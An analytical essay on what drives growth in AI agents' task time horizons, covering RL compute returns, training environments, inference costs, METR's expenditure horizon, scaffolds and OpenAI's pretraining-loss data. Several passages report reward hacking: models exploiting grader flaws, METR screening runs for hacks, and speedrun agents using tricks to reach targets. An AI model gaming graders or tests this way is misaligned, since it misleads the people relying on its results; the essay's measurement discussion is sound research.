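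The individual measurements are too uncertain to determine the growth rate. Growth from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 27 hours in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months. Starting instead from 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, would give a doubling time of less than four months. A better test would be to run the leading models from early and late 2026 on the same long tasks and compare their horizons.

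Some readers of the forecast thought they could already see the slowdown in February in the chart of 80% horizons, where growth seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also found Opus 4.6 on the trend or slightly below it at 80% success, although slightly above it at 50%. This was weak evidence of a slowdown, since the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks.

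One unusually large increase in total compute can also cause a burst of faster growth. Todd noted that Anthropic charged about five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview as for its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. If Anthropic fit several years of normal growth in model size into one release, Mythos would be ahead of the trend, but its successors would not stay ahead.

If growth has continued at the same pace, at least one part of the catch-up argument is wrong or premature. RL may still be a small enough share of compute at some developers to keep growing quickly. Developers may be getting more from each unit of RL compute. Or RL's contribution may have shrunk while another driver's grew, such as longer reasoning at run time, better pretraining or AI's help with research. Forecasters need to know which explanation is right, because better RL methods could keep the horizon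 growing after RL's share of compute stops rising.

### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it throughout on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of its training. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

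$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is RL compute, $R_0$ is the initial success rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. The exponent $B$ sets how quickly the curve rises.

Suppose, with made-up starting values, that a model initially solves 20% of problems, its ceiling is 61% and $B$ is 1. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ it solves about 41%. Ten times as much compute raises this to 57%, but the next tenfold increase adds only three percentage points.

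Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. They found that most changes to the training procedure made the model reach its ceiling sooner without raising the ceiling much, but a few raised it substantially. For example, changing the numerical precision of the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the wrong one.

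These ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so they don't imply a ceiling for the time horizon. A larger model reached a higher success rate with the same method. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that the larger model overtook the smaller one with one-sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining and RL therefore complement each other, and a developer who cut back pretraining to pay for more RL would lose some of the benefit.

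It is also unclear whether the S-shaped curve is the right one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points. Both fit its experiments almost perfectly, because a plateau appears only after far more training than most researchers can afford. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning. Developers have increased RL compute tenfold between generations, so a law that works for a doubling is not much help in predicting how the next model will perform.

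The two laws have very different implications for the time horizon. As Lewis noted, the horizon doubles with roughly every six-point rise in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. If every tenfold increase in RL compute added 12 points, each would quadruple the horizon, which would grow exponentially for as long as RL compute did and the suite had harder tasks left to pass. Under the S-shaped curve, the same increases in compute would produce smaller and smaller gains until developers changed the model, the method or the tasks. Neither law has been fitted to METR's suite.

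Ord tried to estimate the returns for frontier models from the charts OpenAI published with o1. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much inference compute raised the success rate from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart for o3 was consistent with this, with the success rate rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

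Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that an equivalent gain would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needed twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, Ord concluded that it would take about a million times as much RL compute. Developers had already made one increase of about that size, but because they started from a tiny base, it had at most doubled the total cost of training. A second would require about a million times the total compute used to train Grok 4. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before further growth in RL became too expensive.

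Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. It also argues that better methods have probably made RL more efficient since then. Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of an earlier standard method, although they tested it at a much smaller scale than that of o1 or o3.

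A steeper slope would greatly reduce Ord's estimates. If RL became twice as effective per tenfold increase in compute, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and the millionfold one to 1,000-fold. A thousandfold increase is still impossible within a year, but it would take five years if compute quadrupled each year. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. But an efficiency improvement may happen only once, so forecasters cannot assume that the slope will keep getting steeper.

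Results from 2025 gave Ord some support. Greenblatt (2025) had thought that greatly increased RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that large increases in RL had not caused any very large jumps. The growth reported in late 2026 makes a rapid end to RL's contribution less likely, but it doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because other drivers may have sustained the growth.

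### Environments and graders as a bottleneck

More RL compute helps little without suitable tasks. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. The interviewees' main concerns included models that exploit flaws in graders and the difficulty of keeping quality high while hiring more people to build tasks. Builders began with mathematics and coding but now also produce many office tasks, such as filing reports and working with spreadsheets.

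Money does not yet seem to be the main limit. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. That is about a quarter of what the company spent on research compute in 2025. Some environments are also cheap and reusable. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that a working copy of a website for training agents often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. If OpenAI bought 500, they would cost $10 million, and it can reuse them for later models.

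Developers can also afford more expensive tasks as RL runs get larger. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a model might make 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, which would cost $480. If developers use the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would then not be worthwhile if it made the training less effective. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in this conclusion, but the calculation shows why spending on tasks is likely to rise along with spending on compute.

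Longer tasks could make this much more expensive. Suppose a developer pays a skilled person $100 an hour to confirm that a task is possible by completing it. Checking a one-hour task would cost $100, and a one-month task $16,700. At that rate, $1 billion would cover about 60,000 one-month checks, with nothing left to build the tasks. If training tasks had to lengthen as fast as the horizon has grown, the cost of each check would rise tenfold a year. Developers could avoid much of this cost by adapting finished software projects, where people have already done the work, or by using AI systems to build and check tasks.

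Graders also have to become more accurate as tasks get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct solution but also 2% of wrong ones. If a model succeeds half the time, only about one reward in 50 goes to a wrong solution. If it succeeds 1% of the time, as it might on a task far beyond its current horizon, about two rewards in three go to wrong solutions. Training would then teach the model to produce wrong solutions that the grader accepts. Developers can reduce the problem by making tasks harder gradually, but they would still need to find the flaws in the grader that a more capable model can exploit.

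Whether environments become a bottleneck depends largely on how well skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. If an agent can learn to plan and correct its mistakes on day-long tasks and then do the same on month-long ones, developers won't need many month-long environments. The steady WeirdML trend suggests that RL's benefits don't carry over automatically to unfamiliar conditions, but WeirdML doesn't test whether they carry over to longer tasks. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model with the same amount of RL compute, one on tasks of up to an hour and the other on tasks of up to a day, and comparing their success on week-long tasks.

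## Spending at run time and elicitation

Reinforcement learning taught models to write out long chains of reasoning, and each extra step uses more computation. A developer can lengthen an agent's horizon without building a better model by letting it work for longer or giving it better tools and instructions. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while models became 4,000 times larger. If run-time spending produced most of the growth in the horizon, the trend has a limit, because few customers will pay an agent more than they would pay a person for the same work.

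### Success against token budget

To measure how much extra computation helps, evaluators plot the share of an agent's runs that succeed within a given number of tokens. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the curves for many earlier models flattened early. According to AISI, these models lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger token budget mostly raised the cost of a run without making it much more likely to succeed.

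McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew these curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave the agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt, replaced old parts of the record with summaries when it grew too long, and let the agents submit many answers. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the usual budget with a larger one:

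| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
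| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the others and adjusts for the different sizes of the budget increases. The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit. All six models tested on it were still improving when they ran out of tokens, as were all ten models on a set of hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

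McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on six benchmarks. The newer models could solve more of the tasks on all six, solved them more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. Old and new models had the same token limits, so higher limits can't explain these gains. But newer models also benefited more from large budgets, so AISI warns that a test with a small fixed budget can underrate new models more than old ones.

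Computation at run time can replace some training, but inefficiently. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. Models with more training compute did better at every level of inference compute, and in every release period performance levelled off as inference compute increased.

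These curves affect what a time horizon means. METR sets its token limits high enough for success to level off, so its trend includes any growth in how much computation agents can benefit from. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures horizons on hacking tasks, which keeps models comparable over time but misses what newer ones can do with more tokens. A weakness of METR's approach is that a score at the plateau is not well defined if the curve never flattens, as METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of ability.

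### Longer tasks and costlier work

An agent's bill can rise because it takes on longer tasks or because it spends more on tasks of the same length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) argues that only the second kind of growth is unsustainable. Suppose a person costs $w$ per hour and an agent's cost is a share $\rho$ of the person's. The agent's cost for a task at its horizon $h$ is then

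$$K = \rho\, w\, h$$

If wages stay the same, the growth rate of $K$ is the growth rate of $h$ plus the growth rate of $\rho$. Growth in $h$ makes tasks more expensive for people and agents alike, so some growth in $K$ is expected. Growth in $\rho$ brings the agent closer to the point where a person would be cheaper. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found agents use more tokens on tasks that take an expert longer.

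Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, illustrated the argument with invented data. In its illustration, an agent's cost at first rises in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's does. Beyond some length, each doubling of the horizon takes much more computation, perhaps eight times as much on tasks whose results are easy to check. A better model extends the proportional part of the curve, so it can do longer tasks at the same share of human cost. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 came from extending this part of the curve, though it thought the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably came more from extra spending.

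A worked example shows why the share matters more than the bill. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 27 hours, the figure that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. A person costs $120 an hour, the agent costs 3% as much, and the horizon grows tenfold a year, which is roughly the recent pace. The agent's cost per task grows either tenfold or thirtyfold a year:

| Year | Horizon | Person's cost | Agent's cost, growing tenfold | Agent's cost, growing thirtyfold |
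|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | $3,240 | $97 (3%) | $97 (3%) |
| 1 | 270 hours | $32,400 | $970 (3%) | $2,900 (9%) |
| 2 | 2,700 hours | $324,000 | $9,700 (3%) | $87,000 (27%) |
| 3 | 27,000 hours | $3.2 million | $97,000 (3%) | $2.6 million (81%) |

With tenfold growth, the agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same, even as the bills grow. With thirtyfold growth, the agent becomes more expensive than a person early in the fourth year. This happens sooner if the customer has to pay for failed attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so it breaks even when each attempt costs half as much as a person, after about two and a half years.

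The horizon would still grow after that, but more slowly. If doubling the horizon takes eight times the spending, the agent's cost as a share of the human's has to rise only fourfold, because the human's cost doubles too. If that share triples every year, its growth would account for about 0.8 of the 3.3 doublings a year. Once the share stopped rising, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.7.

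### Whether the hourly cost is rising

Ord looked for a rising share in a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon that each agent reached at different levels of spending. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives a cost for each hour that a person would need. Ord marked two points on each curve: the "sweet spot", where this hourly cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where the curve has nearly flattened and spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

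At the sweet spot, hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as agents approached their full horizons. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the engineer's rate, and failed half the time.

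Agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending. If so, people would have to wait for prices to fall before they could afford agents with the newest horizons. Ord also listed weaknesses in the evidence. The chart covered few models, and Ord had not plotted hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of the older o1, so both models may have been several times cheaper than they looked.

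A second, more detailed analysis from Redwood Research used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It multiplied the number of tokens in each run by the model's market price and divided the result by the cost of having a person do the task. For each model, it used the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. Recent leading models completed these tasks for roughly 3% of the human cost, and this share had not risen from one generation to the next.

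Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a spending limit and the amount actually spent. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Yet GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, because the fitted horizon also depends on successes on much longer tasks. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. The second analysis estimates that the method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend.

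Its strongest test counts a run as a success only if it also costs less than a set share of the human cost. After 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with no limit, with a limit of a quarter of the human cost, and with a limit of one thirty-second. If spending a rising share of the human cost had driven the trend, the strictest limit should have slowed it considerably.

This is good evidence that METR's trend up to early 2026 did not depend on agents becoming more expensive relative to people. The 3% figure is less certain. Among tasks of a given length, agents may succeed mainly on those that are cheap for them, and including failures noticeably raised the cost for OpenAI's early reasoning models. The calculation also uses market prices, which would understate agents' costs if developers sold tokens at a loss.

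On short questions, more of the gain seems to have come from extra tokens. One forum analysis attributed 63% of reasoning models' improvement on a set of science questions to longer reasoning, and 92% on practice problems for a mathematics competition, with the rest due to RL itself. By another estimate, the price of running the newest models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Longer tasks can't explain an increase on a fixed set of questions. But these questions cost so little to answer that even large increases may leave the models far cheaper than people.

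Prices may also have changed since the second analysis. Claude Mythos Preview's price is about five times its predecessor's. If it used as many tokens per task as its predecessor, it would cost about 15% as much as a person instead of 3%, which is almost half the way from 3% to parity on a logarithmic scale. METR could show whether this has happened by publishing horizons for its November tasks at several fixed percentages of human cost.

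### The expenditure horizon

Agents can be much cheaper than people on tasks they are able to finish and still be poor value on open-ended work, where there is always more to improve. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress on a problem as a person would with the same money. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the agent's and the person's scores after spending $x$ dollars, then

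$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

which is the largest budget at which the agent still matches the person. The measure assumes that agents start fast and run out of ideas sooner than people. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8% in total. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and corrected those estimates using the interviews. Its final estimate was about 16 hours of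 work for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of computing time, to improve on a record from March 2026. It re-ran their solutions to remove lucky results and found that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speed-up of about 1% and an expenditure horizon of $2,300.

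At the wage METR uses, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, only about 1% of the $250,000 worth of labour that METR thinks people have put into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest depended on tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

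The dollar figures depend heavily on how hard the problem is for people. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The ranking of the top models hardly changes, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for deciding when to hire a person.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less money on them. But the agents' curves were so flat by the end that cheaper experiments would have barely changed the expenditure horizons. As on FrontierMath, newer models benefited more from a large budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, whereas the two oldest models stopped improving early.

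### Scaffolds, token limits and reward hacking

Better elicitation can lengthen a measured horizon even if neither the model nor its budget changes. While using its development tasks to choose a scaffold, METR also fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a faulty tool connection. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and searches for reward hacking, first with software and then with several human reviewers.

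METR has mostly used two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes the next one. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. The agent then takes only the highest-rated action.

In February, METR (2026) found no clear advantage from commercial scaffolds, which readers had often suspected would do better. It tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had designed for their own models, and resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR had given Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task, and raising this to 32 million with Claude Code barely changed the model's horizon.

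Commercial scaffolds may do worse in METR's tests than in normal use, because their designers expect a person to check in. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

An unsuitable scaffold can make a large difference. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, shows how much its horizon depended on the scaffold and on other decisions:

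| Procedure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual procedure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Reward hacks count as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks left out | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Codex scaffold, slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |

Counting reward hacks as successes would lengthen the horizon by half a doubling, or about two months of growth at the recent pace. The Codex scaffold shortened the horizon by at least 1.4 doublings. Differences of this size matter when comparing two models released a few months apart, but they can't explain much of the long-run trend, because the horizon has doubled more than 15 times since 2019.

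Feedback during a task is another form of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues told some agents after each answer whether it was correct. With this feedback, further attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 percentage points, compared with 9 points without it. In real work, an agent can get this feedback only where something can check its answers, such as a program that tests code. Even the 9-point gain may be optimistic, since a user without an answer key would not know which of the agent's answers to keep.

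### What can be gained only once

Raising agents' cost as a share of human cost gives a one-time gain in the horizon. If the share is now 3%, it can rise 33-fold before agents cost as much as people. If each doubling of the horizon requires the share to quadruple, this leaves room for about 2.5 doublings, or nine months of growth at the recent pace. If customers also pay for the half of attempts that fail, it leaves room for about two doublings, or seven months. Developers could use up this room quickly, which would appear as a burst of growth in METR's data.

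Fixing a poor scaffold or raising a token limit that is too low is also a one-time gain for a given model. METR's simple scaffolds already match the commercial ones, and quadrupling the budget barely helps, so the models it tested in early 2026 probably had little left to gain from such fixes. If evaluators keep their old settings, they could again underestimate newer models that can use much larger budgets or divide work among many agents.

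Cheaper computing can lengthen the horizon each year, but only slowly. If tokens cost a quarter as much, an agent can use four times as many for the same fraction of what a human would cost. In Redwood Research's illustration, that doubles the agent's horizon. At that rate, chips that provide 30% more computing per dollar each year would add only about a fifth of a doubling a year. Better algorithms can reduce the cost of a given level of performance much faster.

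The improvement with the most room to compound is agents' ability to keep making progress for longer before their performance levels off. This ability comes from training, so run-time spending cannot sustain the trend by itself. Training on longer tasks also costs more, even if running an agent still costs the same share of a human's wage. At 3% of a $120 hourly wage, one attempt at a month-long task costs about $600, which is little for a customer who would otherwise pay a person $20,000. But a developer who uses the task for RL might need 64 attempts, which would cost over $38,000, about 80 times Mechanize's estimate of $480 for a task today. Customers could therefore afford to run agents on month-long tasks long before developers can afford to train on large numbers of them.

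## Algorithmic progress and the 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Developers can lengthen the horizon without buying more chips if they learn to train an equally capable model with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues put this algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but estimates vary so widely that it could account for anywhere from a small part to most of the horizon's recent growth. New evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, began to fall several times faster in early 2026.

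### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress use the training compute, capability scores and release dates of past models. The simplest method is to pick a score and find the least compute used to train any model that reached it in each year. If that minimum fell from $10^{24}$ FLOP to $10^{23}$ in two years, algorithms improved about 3.2-fold a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data to separate the effect of compute from that of release date.

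Epoch AI's review of these estimates attributes their wide spread mainly to a lack of good data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a long trend. With only a handful of models at a given score, the simple method has produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. The statistical method needs stronger assumptions. For example, an earlier estimate by the review's author assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than that estimate.

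Estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining have error bars that together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review still finds progress of several-fold a year likely, because different methods all suggest that it is fast. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. The review's best guess, including improvements in training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

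This interval is too wide to be much help in explaining the time horizon. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured on open models, 0.45, gives a rough conversion:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Horizon doublings per year | Share of the recent pace (3.3 doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.45 | 14% |
| 3.5-fold | 0.8 | 24% |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 45% |
| 50-fold | 2.5 | 76% |

If training compute grows fivefold a year and that growth accounts for one doubling of task length, algorithms would have to improve about 34-fold a year to account for the remaining doublings. That rate is far above the best guess for algorithmic progress but within its uncertainty interval.

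### Better ideas, larger runs or better data

GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, have fairly similar designs. Both are transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Yet algorithmic progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

Some of the difference may come from methods that work better in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. At $10^{15}$ FLOP the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Between those two points, the advantage grows roughly as a power of compute:

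$$\text{efficiency gain} \propto C^{0.42}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.6. If a developer adopted the transformer, invented nothing else and increased its training compute fivefold every year, its algorithms would seem to improve almost twofold a year when measured against the LSTM.

The curves give a total gain of more than 20,000 times when extended to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The gain averages 2.23-fold a year, well below the review's best guess. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above $10^{18}$ FLOP, so their result depends on extending the curves across five orders of magnitude.

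If they are right, algorithmic progress and compute are not separate drivers. Slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress immediately, even if researchers had as many ideas as before.

How much algorithmic progress would slow depends on how often developers measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of 3.3 times. The gain would have been only 2.5 times if it had used the 2026 algorithms with the 2025 amount of compute. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute explains about a quarter of the reported progress. Training runs don't grow enough in a single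 year to inflate the figure much, but they do over a decade, as in the comparison between transformers and LSTMs.

Better data is the other likely source. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter text heavily, adjust the data mixture and generate synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They also train small models on the outputs of larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

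*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the effects of training recipes and data separately. It took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years. It concluded that most of the progress came from data. The largest run used $10^{19}$ FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute for Grok 4, so methods that help only at large scale would have looked weaker than they are.

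Epoch AI's review concludes that scale and data both matter but may not account for the whole gain. Capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The distinction matters for a forecast because if compute growth slowed, gains that depend on scale would shrink, but developers could keep improving their data.

### What OpenAI measured

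In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. Progress in prediction would then be a more basic measure than any benchmark. OpenAI tested its base models (models that have finished pretraining but not RL) from GPT-3.5 onwards on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training.

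The measure is log-perplexity. A model reads the code one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

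If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three correct tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their mean, $L$, is 1.03. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 2.8, so the model's predictions are as uncertain on average as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the correct token rose by 2% a year at the older rate and rises by 17% a year at the newer one.

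The ratio of seven is uncertain because the steeper part of the line is based on only a few models. METR finds that loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

The ratio is also large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model, which METR left out of its fit, has an even lower loss.

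OpenAI's pretraining methods may have improved even where the plotted loss is flat. A developer that finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute can train a better model, or train an equally good one for less. In the second case, its algorithms are ten times as efficient but its loss is unchanged. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

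### What the loss leaves out

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the code into tokens. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 100. If the passage has 250 tokens, the loss is 0.40. If another tokenizer splits it into 225 longer tokens, the loss is 0.44, although the model predicts the passage just as well. That difference of 0.04 is as large as two years of decline at the pre-2026 rate.

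GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer splits text into fewer, longer tokens, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerates the later bend. A tokenizer change could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The set also contains only code, and developers have increasingly focused their training on code. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. For this reason, *pretraining progress is mostly data* did not compare its models by their loss on a fixed set of text.

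Measuring loss on code rather than other text may matter less than critics feared. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses rose and fell together, and using one instead of another barely changed the results. OpenAI's own codebase could still be unusual in a way that affects its loss measurements, but outsiders cannot test this.

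Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of RL, because OpenAI measures it before RL begins. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. If the index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace since 2024.

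Even in pretraining, equal falls in loss are not equal amounts of progress. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall below a floor, $L_\infty$, which nobody knows for code like OpenAI's. In many experiments, loss approaches its floor as a power law in effective compute, $AC$:

$$L = L_\infty + k\,(AC)^{-\alpha}$$

If the floor were 0.3, reducing the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a sixth of the avoidable part, while reducing it from 0.5 to 0.4 would remove half and take much more additional compute. Under this formula, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means effective compute is growing at more than seven times its earlier rate. That sounds implausible for a company whose total computing power was already growing about fourfold a year, unless very little of that growth had been reaching its base models.

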